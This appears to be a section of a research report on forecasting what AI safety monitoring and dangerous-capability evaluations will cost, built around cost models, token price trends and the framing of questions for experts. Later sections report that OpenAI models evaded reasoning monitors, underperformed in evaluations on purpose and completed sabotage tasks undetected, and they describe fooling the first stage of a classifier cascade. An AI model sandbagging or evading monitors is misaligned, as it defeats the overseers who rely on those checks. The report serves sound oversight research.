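| 8% | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 6% | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| 5% | never | never |

Human review costs 5% as much as the agent's inference however cheap the monitors become, so the overhead approaches 5% without reaching it. Small disagreements about the threshold therefore make a large difference to the date when the threshold is close to 5%. If *k* is 2, lowering the threshold from 12% to 10% delays the date by about half a year, while lowering it from 8% to 6% delays it by more than a year and a half.

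People account for a third of the monitoring cost in the example today, and for 80% after three years with *k* = 2. *Agentic Security* gives this pattern some support. It reports that in security scanning, human review of false alarms dominates the cost of a scan once the developer routes the inference sensibly. Security scanning isn't monitoring, and a developer could choose to review very few alerts. But a forecaster who asks the experts only about chips and model prices may miss the larger part of the future cost.

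A better second stage can lower the floor. If it halves the share of actions sent to people, human review costs 2.5%, and with *k* = 2 the overhead reaches 5% after about two years. A forecast of "never" therefore depends on *q* and *h* staying constant, so experts should estimate their future values too, even though price lists don't include them. The formula takes as given how fast *k* has changed and which thresholds developers accept.

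### Why cheaper tokens do not lower the overhead

In the formula, *k* is the factor by which the monitors' cost falls each year relative to the agent's. It doesn't include a general fall in token prices, which reduces both costs by the same factor and so cancels out of *a* and *b*. For example, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 real conversations for Anthropic's first classifiers and used the average number of tokens in the requests and answers to work out how much text each classifier would read and write. If every token then costs half as much, the cost ratio stays the same.

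Human wages don't fall when token prices do, so the cancelling is incomplete. The table shows the invented system before and after all token prices halve.

| | Today | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Cheap check and stronger monitor | $5,050 | $2,525 |
| Human review | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total monitoring bill | $7,550 | $5,025 |
| Overhead | 15.1% | 20.1% |

The dollar cost of monitoring falls by a third, but the percentage overhead rises by a third. The compute part of the overhead is still 10.1%, but *h* has doubled because a $25 review now costs 1,000 times as much as the action being reviewed. Monitoring would therefore look more affordable to a developer who budgets in dollars and less affordable to one who budgets by percentage.

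More generally, suppose the agent's cost per action falls by a factor *g* each year and the monitors' cost per check falls by a factor *m*. Then *k* = *m* / *g*, and the human part grows by a factor *g* each year if wages and the share reviewed stay the same. With *g* = 1.2 and *m* = 2.4, *k* is 2. The overhead falls to 10% after about 1.6 years and rises above 10% again after about 3.1 years, so the technique would be affordable for only about a year and a half. The crossing date alone would not show this, so the model should output the overhead for every year.

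Whether *g* is above 1 depends on what developers do with cheaper tokens. If they let the agent think for longer or attempt larger tasks, each action may cost as much as before.

### What does lower it

The compute part of the overhead falls when the monitor becomes smaller relative to the agent, when the low-compute check escalates less often, or when the monitor reuses computation the agent has already done. Anthropic's classifiers show all of these effects. Anthropic attributes the drop in overhead from 23.7% to about 1% to a new design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives enough detail to trace much of that reduction to specific changes. Moving from one large classifier to two stages cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

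The next step replaced the first-stage model with a probe. Nearly nine-tenths of the saving came from sharing computation instead of running that model, and the rest came from escalating less of the traffic.

Probes are one way to share computation. *Representation Re-use* also tests a monitor that shares all but the last layer of the main model and retrains its own copy of that layer. On the illustrative figures, this monitor adds 4.25% to computation, and it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds 25%. Another method appends a short question to the text the model has already processed, asking whether it contains harmful information, and reads the answer with a probe. This adds about 3%, even though it uses the whole large model's processing of the text.

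Savings of this kind can bring the crossing date forward abruptly. If a redesign reduced *b* from 5 to 2 in the invented example, the overhead would drop at once from 15.1% to 9.1%, below the 10% threshold, without any change in prices. A smooth yearly factor describes such a jump poorly. An expert who expects one might give a probability that it happens by a certain year, and the forecaster can then add the jump to the simulation as a separate event.

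A design with lower overhead may also catch fewer attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had not tested their methods against attackers who knew about them, and they point out that a two-stage system creates a new target. If an attacker can get the weak first stage to rate a prompt as clearly safe, the prompt never reaches the stronger model. Some of the fall in overhead would then come from reduced safety, and a forecast of the fixed-safety cost would have to exclude that part.

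### Evaluations become more expensive as models improve

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. A developer or outside auditor pays for them once per model, so their cost, unlike that of monitoring, can't be measured relative to ongoing inference. More capable models also take more work to evaluate.

Cottier's talk on the rising cost of evaluations explains why this can happen while AI gets cheaper. Reasoning models perform better the more computation they spend on a problem, so finding the limits of a new one means paying for long runs. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of performance, such as matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, falls quickly. Evaluators can't wait for the price to fall, because by the time a capability is cheap to test, it is also cheap to use, and it is too late for a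 useful early warning. The keeping-pace cost is therefore the one that matters for evaluations. Cottier adds that it is unclear whether prices will keep falling this fast.

Bova's simulation of evaluation lags turns this into a cost function. It measures the difficulty *x* of a task as the base-2 logarithm of the number of seconds a skilled person needs, so each extra unit of difficulty means a task that takes twice as long. Bova used data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and estimated for each model how the cost of an attempt rises with difficulty. He adjusted for the fact that failed attempts are typically cheaper. The result was

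*c*(*x*) = 2^(*x*/*d*), with *d* ≈ 1,

which means that the cost of a task roughly doubles when its length in human time doubles.

A full evaluation in this model covers every difficulty from tasks that the AI system completes 90% of the time to tasks that it completes 10% of the time. It contains a fixed number of tasks, *m*, for each unit of difficulty. (This *m* is unrelated to the decline factor for monitors.) Adding up the costs between the easiest difficulty, *lo*, and the hardest, *hi*, gives

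total cost = *m* × *d* × (2^(*hi*/*d*) − 2^(*lo*/*d*)) / ln 2.

When *d* is 1, the two powers of 2 are the lengths of the longest and shortest tasks in seconds, so the total cost is proportional to the difference between them. Suppose a model completes half of all two-hour tasks, and a full evaluation runs from 15-minute to 16-hour tasks. The cost is then proportional to 16 − 0.25 = 15.75 hours. If a successor completes half of all four-hour tasks, the evaluation has to run from 30-minute to 32-hour tasks, and the cost doubles.

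Later data support the direction of this relationship but leave its strength uncertain. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares human time with the fewest tokens that any agent needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Tokens rise as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Bova's *d* of 1 corresponds to an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the length of a task raises its cost by only 62%. The article also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise more steeply than either exponent implies, so forecasters have reason to use a wide range for *d*.

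The total cost includes staff time as well as tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per evaluation, with several human reviewers checking the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. People must also write the tasks and establish how long they take a person. The test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times, and the others relied on estimates. Bova lists staff budgets and research time among the costs to add to his model.

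### When the budget runs out

Bova supposes that an evaluator can afford only part of a full evaluation and drops the hardest tasks first. In the example, half the budget pays for a difference of 7.875 hours, so the longest task is about 8 hours instead of 16. A tenth of the budget pays for 1.575 hours, so the longest task is about 1 hour 50 minutes. With that smaller budget, the evaluator tests almost no tasks longer than those the model already completes half the time.

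An AI system could cross a critical level of ability without the tests detecting it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) had already modelled this risk in general terms. It estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Suppose the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate of 0.5 per unit of danger. The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is then 1 − e^(−0.5*z*) when the system is *z* units beyond it, or 39% at one unit and 86% at four. If there are no tests above the threshold, the chance is zero however far beyond it the system is.

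The 2025 simulation estimates the effect of those missing tests. It generates an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030 at different budgets and compares two ways of interpreting the results. The threshold is a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours.

The first reading follows common practice: it adds up success rates, giving harder levels more weight. This worked only when the evaluator had close to the full budget. With less, detection came late, and in a growing share of simulations it never came. Suppose a benchmark has five levels of difficulty worth 1 to 5 points, and the evaluator sets the danger threshold at 10 of the 15 points. If the budget covers only the three easiest levels, even a perfect score is 6, which is below the threshold.

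METR's method instead fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Because the curve extends beyond the hardest task tested, the method detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. Bova recommends that evaluators use the method more widely.

That recommendation is sensible, but the simulation probably makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Bova generated the successes and failures from the same family of curves that the method fits, and gave every future model the same slope, although he found that real slopes vary considerably. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI systems doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from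 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator who could run only short tasks would be extrapolating from the range where the curve fits worst.

The evaluator in Bova's simulation removes hard tasks altogether, but a real evaluator may keep them and limit how many tokens the agent can use. The agent then runs out of tokens on the longest tasks, and these failures lower the fitted curve. When AISI raised the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A tight budget can therefore cause a lag even with the better method. Bova's measure of lag also understates the problem when many simulations never detect the crossing, because it is the median of only those that do.

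### A faster trend than Bova assumed

Bova took the 7-month doubling time for time horizons from METR's original study. METR's January 2026 update still gives 196 days, or about 7 months, for the whole series since 2019, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected another mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the exact figures are provisional. The table shows how much the cost of a full evaluation would grow each year at constant token prices.

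| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth with Bova's exponent of 1 | Yearly growth with an exponent of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 7.3 times |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, dangerous abilities may arrive later than the benchmark suggests. The evaluator's bill would still grow as before, because it depends on how well models do on the test tasks.

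In Bova's model, the doubling time affects when evaluators face the largest cost more than how large that cost is. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 291-hour threshold is about 55 times as long. With an exponent of 1, a full evaluation at the threshold would cost about 55 times as much as one at 320 minutes, whatever the speed of progress. Evaluators would have about 3.4 years to find the money at a 7-month doubling time, 2.1 years at 131 days, and 1.4 years at 89 days. They would also need more long tasks than now exist, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite.

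## How fast the cost drivers change

The crossing date depends heavily on *k*, the factor by which the monitors' cost falls each year relative to the agent's. Nobody has published a *k* for monitoring. But the stronger stages of most monitoring systems are language models, whose prices have been public for several years, so a forecaster can start with those prices. Published estimates of how fast they fall range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year.

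### Price records for language models

Epoch AI measures how fast the price per token falls for a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. It records the price of each cheaper model that reaches that level. Matching GPT-4 on those questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, and Epoch AI's fitted trend is a 40-fold fall per year. Cottier's range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year comes from the same data, which cover six benchmarks.

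The high end, roughly 900-fold per year, is somewhat doubtful. It describes the price of equalling GPT-4o on the same science questions, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months of 2024. That is a 60-fold fall across four models, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to a full year. Epoch AI warns that the steepest drops are recent and may not last.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the cost of a whole benchmark run, rather than the price per token, changed over time at a constant score. They calculated the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest market price between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for models on the price-performance frontier, those for which no earlier model was both better and cheaper. Across all models, the yearly factor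 was a little over half as large. The software-engineering estimate is the least reliable because it uses 21 prices, compared with 138 for the science questions.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices of the kind that statistical agencies use. One follows each model's own list price from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell by only 7% a year. Another allows for newer models being better:

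change in adjusted log price = change in average log price − (*β* × change in average capability),

where *β* is how much more buyers pay for each unit of capability. Average list prices rose by 0.07 a year in logs and the capability term came to 0.58, so the adjusted price fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and from January to July 2026 there was no fall at all.

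The result also depends on how Zhu measures capability. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the models' ranking, but under one statistical treatment it cut the yearly fall from 0.75 to 0.35.

Zhu also tried to price completed tasks. Depending on the time window, the resulting index rose by 0.31 or 0.79 a year in logs or fell by 0.48, and every interval includes zero, so Zhu withdrew the first version's per-task result in the November 2026 revision. The main problem is that the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months.

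Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. According to Zhu, they found that this minimum cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, the same rate Epoch AI gave in a September 2026 article.

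The last column of the table applies each rate to the invented system from the cost model, whose overhead reaches 10% when *k*ᵗ = 2.02. The calculation holds the agent's cost per action constant and changes the monitors' cost in line with the prices.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Unit | Yearly decline factor | Years to a 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | The model | Token | 1.07 | 10 |
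| Du, mid tier | The market tier | Token | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Zhu, adjusted | Capability | Token | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Du, economy tier | The market tier | Token | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Benchmark run | 5 to 10 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Performance | Task | 13 | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score | Token | 9 to 900 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

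Some of the gap between the estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues comes from reasoning models, which generate more tokens. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates four times as many tokens per task, the price per token has fallen 10-fold but the price per task only 2.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute the gap to Epoch AI's data starting earlier, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and to each of its trends being based on far fewer models.

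How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability required. On the science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A forecaster therefore has to decide how capable the monitor must be before choosing a rate. If a weak model is good enough, most of the saving may already have happened.

Zhu's adjusted index falls more slowly partly because it averages over all models on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest ones. Averaging can't explain the whole difference, because even the lowest price among models of above-median capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year in Zhu's data. The period probably matters too, since Zhu's data begin about when Epoch AI's prices end.

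The 7% figure applies to a developer who rents a monitor and keeps using the same one. The example of the three costs assumed that the cost of running a given model halves each year, but list prices of existing models have barely changed. The savings come from switching to newer models, so a forecast that includes those savings should also include the cost of testing each replacement.

These costs all fell for a fixed model or a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. If the agent's cost triples and the monitoring cost stays the same, overhead falls to a third of its previous level, even with no progress in monitoring. But if the monitor also has to be a frontier model to keep pace with the agent, both costs rise and *k* may be close to 1.

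Prices also differ from costs. A developer that runs its own monitor saves nothing when competition reduces other companies' profit margins. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to their cost because anyone can run them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left about a 3-fold yearly improvement, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

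*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure as 3.22 for the science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It also notes that developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. The saving shows up in the price of inference, but the owner of a monitor would have to pay for the extra training.

Hardware improvements cancel out of *k* if the agent and the monitor use the same chips and the agent's compute per action stays constant. The algorithmic figure is then probably the best starting value for a fixed-safety forecast, although answering science questions is a different skill from spotting a harmful action. Using this figure, the invented crossing date is about seven months away if human review stays at 5%, with a range of four to twenty months.

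Efficiency gains that don't show up in chip counts also cancel out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, which lowers the cost of running both the agent and the monitor.

### Longer tasks and human labour

Agents are taking on longer tasks, and cheaper tokens may not make up for the extra computing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this argument but objects that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last.

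AISI's token counts suggest that AI doesn't become more expensive relative to human labour as tasks get longer. This comparison matters for monitoring because people review the alerts. At constant wages, labour cost is proportional to the length of the task, while AISI's token counts rise as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 0.7, an eight-hour task takes 4.3 times as many tokens as a one-hour task but eight times as much labour, so the AI's cost relative to a person's falls by almost half. With an exponent of 1.0, the ratio doesn't change.

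In AISI's rounded examples, by contrast, an hour-long task takes a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task but only 60 times as much labour, so the AI becomes about 17 times more expensive relative to a person. The exponents deserve more weight because they come from measured tasks, but they are based on the fewest tokens that any agent needed, so they may not predict typical costs well.

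A ten-minute human review of a monitored agent adds a smaller percentage to a large token bill than to a small one, but the reviewer may need more than ten minutes to follow a long session. The relative cost of human review, *h*, could therefore rise or fall.

### Extending a trend through time

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that no forecasting method has general acceptance as the best, and that the choice depends partly on the data and experts available. For costs, there are two standard ways to extend a record. The first is Moore's law, which began as a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost falls exponentially with time:

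*c*ₜ = *c*₀ / *k*ᵗ,

where *c*₀ is today's cost, *c*ₜ is the cost after *t* years and *k* is the yearly decline factor.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this rule on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one, they used costs up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

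A forecast then has two sources of error. Over a horizon of *τ* years, the new shocks accumulate and contribute *τ* to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly change from *m* past changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which contributes *τ*²/*m*. In units of the variance of one year's shock,

expected squared error = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

For *m* = 4 and *τ* = 4, this is 4 + 16/4 = 8. A one-year forecast from the same record gives 1.25, so forecasting four years ahead instead of one makes the squared error more than six times as large.

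The four-year figure of 8 assumes the forecaster knows how large the shocks usually are. If the forecaster estimates their size from the same short record, Farmer and Lafond multiply the figure by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of past changes. With four past changes, the multiplier is 3 and the figure rises to 24. With twenty, the four-year figure is only about 5.4, including the multiplier.

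Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also fluctuate more. For a cost that halves each year, their fitted line gives yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.55 in logs. This value is rough because only one of their technologies, DNA sequencing, improved faster than that. Suppose a check costs $16 today and four past yearly changes show this trend and volatility. The median forecast for four years from now is $1, but the 90% interval runs from about 3 cents to $38, so the cost might even rise.

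Collecting prices every month would not improve the estimate of the trend much, because the average yearly change depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them. A better estimate of the trend requires data covering more years. More frequent prices would still improve the estimate of the shocks.

Monitoring has an even shorter record, with only one change between two generations, when Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Treating this as one yearly change gives a four-year squared error of 4 + 16/1 = 20, even if the size of the shocks is known from elsewhere. If it isn't, the full formula can't be used, because it requires *m* to be greater than 3.

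Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs showed no statistically significant improvement. Their test is therefore less informative about costs that may not be falling, such as the keeping-pace cost of monitoring. They recommend using extrapolation and expert opinion side by side.

### Extending a trend through experience

The second standard method is Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative output, the total amount produced so far:

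*c*(*x*) = *c*₀ × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*w*).

Here *x*₀ is cumulative output today, *x* is cumulative output at the later date, and *w* sets how strongly cost depends on cumulative output. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, or 1 − 2^(−*w*). With a learning rate of 20%, *w* is about 0.32, and the cost halves after 3.1 doublings, when cumulative output is 8.6 times today's level.

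If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage each year, Wright's law and Moore's law produce the same cost curve. An earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite found them about equally accurate. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. For example, a legal requirement that every developer monitor its agents would bring the crossing date forward under Wright's law but leave it unchanged under Moore's law.

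Cumulative output is easy to define for solar panels, but for a monitor it might mean the tokens checked, the alerts people have reviewed or the designs engineers have built. Suppose that in one year total tokens checked grow tenfold, total alerts reviewed double, and engineers add a fifth design to the existing four. With the same 20% learning rate, the cost after that year is 48%, 80% or 93% of today's, depending on the measure.

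Tokens look like the weakest of these choices, because running the same monitor a billion more times doesn't by itself make the next run cheaper. Engineers learn by building new designs and studying old failures, and reviewers learn by handling alerts. So it may make sense to use designs for the computing cost and alerts for the labor cost.

The forecaster must also decide which experience to count. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examined this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). PEM starts from an installed base of about 24 gigawatts, almost all of it alkaline, if experience with either type lowers the cost of both, but from about 1 gigawatt if only experience with PEM counts.

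Both versions use a 20% learning rate, so halving the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, takes the same number of doublings in capacity. But doubling 24 gigawatts of capacity costs far more than doubling 1 gigawatt.

| Target for PEM stacks, starting from $600 per kilowatt | Spending needed if types share experience | Spending needed if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| $300 per kilowatt | about $60 billion | about $3 billion |
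| $100 per kilowatt | over $890 billion | about $41 billion |

Separate learning looks like an advantage here only because PEM starts from a small base. If Western and Chinese manufacturers also learn separately, each region has to complete the capacity doublings itself, so reaching a cost target in both regions takes more total capacity.

A forecaster would face the same choice with probes. Suppose developers have checked 24 trillion tokens with monitors, including 1 trillion with probes, and then check another 8 trillion with probes. The cost of probes falls by 9% if experience with any monitor counts, but by 51% if only experience with probes does.

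Learning may be local for some parts of a system and shared for others. Atouife and Jenkins compare learning within one country with worldwide learning for the plant and construction work around the stack. Bringing those costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt in the United States takes 54 gigawatts of American capacity if learning is local, or 189 gigawatts worldwide if it is shared. In monitoring, published probe designs can spread between companies, but the skill of one company's reviewers probably stays there.

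Atouife and Jenkins chose a simplified scenario to isolate the effect of these assumptions, so the twentyfold gap is not a prediction for electrolysers, let alone monitors. They advise running several learning models instead of relying on one. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) face a similar lack of data in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, because nobody has operated a fusion plant commercially and many cost records are confidential. They include uncertainty about learning in the cost distribution itself. A forecaster of monitoring costs could do the same by giving each learning model a probability and using those probabilities to pick a model at random for each simulation run.

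### The drivers without a record

Neither law can be applied to four drivers of overhead, because they have no public time series, only scattered values from different systems.

| Driver | Where it enters the cost model | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor size relative to the agent | *a* and *b*, the costs of the two automated checks | Individual pairings, such as a 4-billion-parameter monitor on a 32-billion-parameter model |
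| Escalation rate | *p*, the share sent to the stronger monitor | 5.5% in Anthropic's live trial, about 8% for Google's Gemini probe |
| False-alarm rate | *p* and *q*, the share sent to a person | 12.2% of safe responses for one laboratory probe |
| Review time per alert | *h*, the relative cost of human review | OpenAI's half-hour limit for dismissing serious alarms, which is a deadline and not an average |

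These values don't form a trend. Anthropic's escalation rate fell from 10% to 5.5% because engineers replaced the first stage, so the drop is no basis for predicting next year's rate.

Each driver also depends on decisions that developers have yet to make. The monitor's size relative to the agent depends on whether developers upgrade the monitor whenever they upgrade the agent. They can lower the escalation rate at any time by accepting more missed attacks. False alarms depend on how suspicious an agent's ordinary work looks, which may change as agents get access to more tools. Review time depends on the reviewers' software and how much of a session they must read.

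Forecasters will therefore have to get these four quantities from experts.

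## Putting the questions to experts

The engineers who run monitoring systems for AI developers know the most about escalation rates and review times, but most of them must keep the figures secret, and their employers have an interest in the answer. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, because a developer that opposes a monitoring rule gains from a high estimate, while one that advertises its monitoring gains from a low one.

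The same problem arises with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who write one may be trying to show that their system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. It recommends bringing in challengers to look for flaws, first from elsewhere in the company and then from outside. A cost panel could similarly have one person argue that an engineer's figure is too low and another that it is too high. This only works if the challengers see enough detail to dispute the figure.

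Outside researchers can speak freely, but they rarely see real traffic, where costs can differ widely from laboratory results. For example, the cost of Anthropic's probe-led cascade relative to the larger classifier was more than five times as high on live traffic as the laboratory result had suggested.

Trained forecasters are used to expressing uncertainty as probabilities, but most have never run a monitor. At the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants thought good generalist forecasters could match specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted they could do so on new and highly technical questions, and the participants did not settle the disagreement.

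It therefore makes sense to ask different people different questions. Engineers can estimate the relative cost of the stronger monitor, and the people who handle alerts can estimate review times. Outside researchers can estimate how much a probe would have to escalate to reach a given detection rate. Forecasters are most useful for the overall date, which also depends on budgets and regulation. The drawback is that nobody on such a panel considers all the drivers together.

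Asking for ratios makes secrecy less of a problem. An engineer can say that checking an escalated action costs five times as much as producing it without revealing either cost. An independent body could also collect the figures and publish only the combined result. Workshop participants cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, because it began as a response to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators. But combining the figures hides little when there are few contributors. If two developers contribute and the body publishes the average, each can work out the other's figure.

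### Rewriting a bad question

Two experts could agree on every fact and still give different dates when asked "When will monitoring be affordable?", because each has to decide what the question means.

| Part of the question | What the bad version leaves open | What a better version fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A probe, a second model or human review | All three in stages |
| Detection rate | Any rate at all | At least 90% of a stated set of harmful tasks |
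| Workload | Chat, coding or internal research | All sessions of the best-selling coding agent |
| Costs counted | Compute alone, or staff as well | Compute and reviewers' wages |
| Denominator | The developer's budget, revenue or inference bill | The cost of running the same agent unmonitored |
| Date | Whenever the expert thinks it will happen | The 30 days ending 31 December 2028 |
| Answer | One date | Quantiles at 5%, 50% and 95% |

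A version that an expert can answer would be:

> Consider the best-selling coding agent during the 30 days ending 31 December 2028. A probe reads every session, a language model examines what the probe flags, and people review what the language model cannot clear. Together they catch at least 90% of 500 secret sabotage tasks that testers tell the agent to carry out covertly. What will this monitoring cost, counting compute and reviewers' wages, as a percentage of the cost of running the same agent without it? Give the values you think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

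The revised question no longer includes the word "affordable". Whether monitoring will cost 8% differs from whether a developer would pay that much, and the engineers who know the cost may have no say in the budget. The question also sets no limit on false alarms, because the cost includes reviewers' wages. A monitor that caught everything by flagging everything would therefore be expensive.

The organisers still need a way to find out the true figure, which developers may never publish. Cancelling the question if no developer runs such a system by the end of 2028 would make the forecasts too low, because developers are most likely to run one if it is cheap, and experts would be forecasting the cost only for those cases. A safer plan is for the organisers to build the system themselves around an open-weight agent, measure its cost on the date the question specifies, and tell the experts beforehand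 that this measurement will settle the question. This ensures there will be an answer, though the cost may differ from what a large developer pays.

### Why the detection rate has to be fixed

A monitor can become less effective even as it becomes cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI was then monitoring all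 of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it called "significant compute cost".

The decline has continued in at least some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is sometimes better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. They studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what they write. Stronger base models and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve the second. They acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect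 proxies for monitorability.

Suppose a monitor now catches 90% of an agent's harmful actions and adds 20% to the agent's cost. Two experts agree that in two years it will add only 5% but catch only 70% of a newer agent's harmful actions. The organisers ask both experts for "the overhead of monitoring". The first answers 5%. The second assumes that the developer will still want to catch 90% and will add another monitor at the same price. If that monitor catches 70% of what the first one misses, the two together catch 91%, so this expert answers 10%. The organisers would record a twofold disagreement, even though the experts agree about the monitor's cost and performance. If the second monitor tended to miss the same actions as the first, reaching 90% would add more than 10%.

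The experts also need to know who performs the harmful actions. If the test uses transcripts recorded in 2026, newer agents' skill at hiding doesn't affect the result, and the experts are forecasting the fixed-safety cost. If testers tell the 2028 agent to carry out the same tasks covertly, as in the question above, the result reflects the loss of monitorability, and the forecast is closer to the keeping-pace cost.

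OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests may overstate how much harm gets through in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Astra may therefore try to do harm less often but be harder to catch when it does.

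### Asking for the date or for the drivers

The organisers can ask experts for the crossing date directly, or ask for an estimate of each cost driver and calculate the date from those. The choice matters because forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave very different answers with the two methods.

A direct question lets experts use everything they know, including things the cost model leaves out. An engineer who expects a redesign that merges two stages of checking can give an earlier date. But the organisers can't see why one expert says 2027 and another says 2031. They also have to ask everyone again when new data arrive, because they can't tell which part of an answer the data should change. And experts have to combine a falling compute cost with a constant staffing cost in their heads, which is hard for most people, when a computer could easily do the arithmetic.

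Questions about drivers mostly have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues for detailed numbers because they let experts pinpoint where they disagree. If a developer later publishes its escalation rate, the forecaster can replace that one input and keep the rest. But a model built from drivers can't include a redesign that nobody asked about, and the drivers may be related in ways that separate answers don't reveal.

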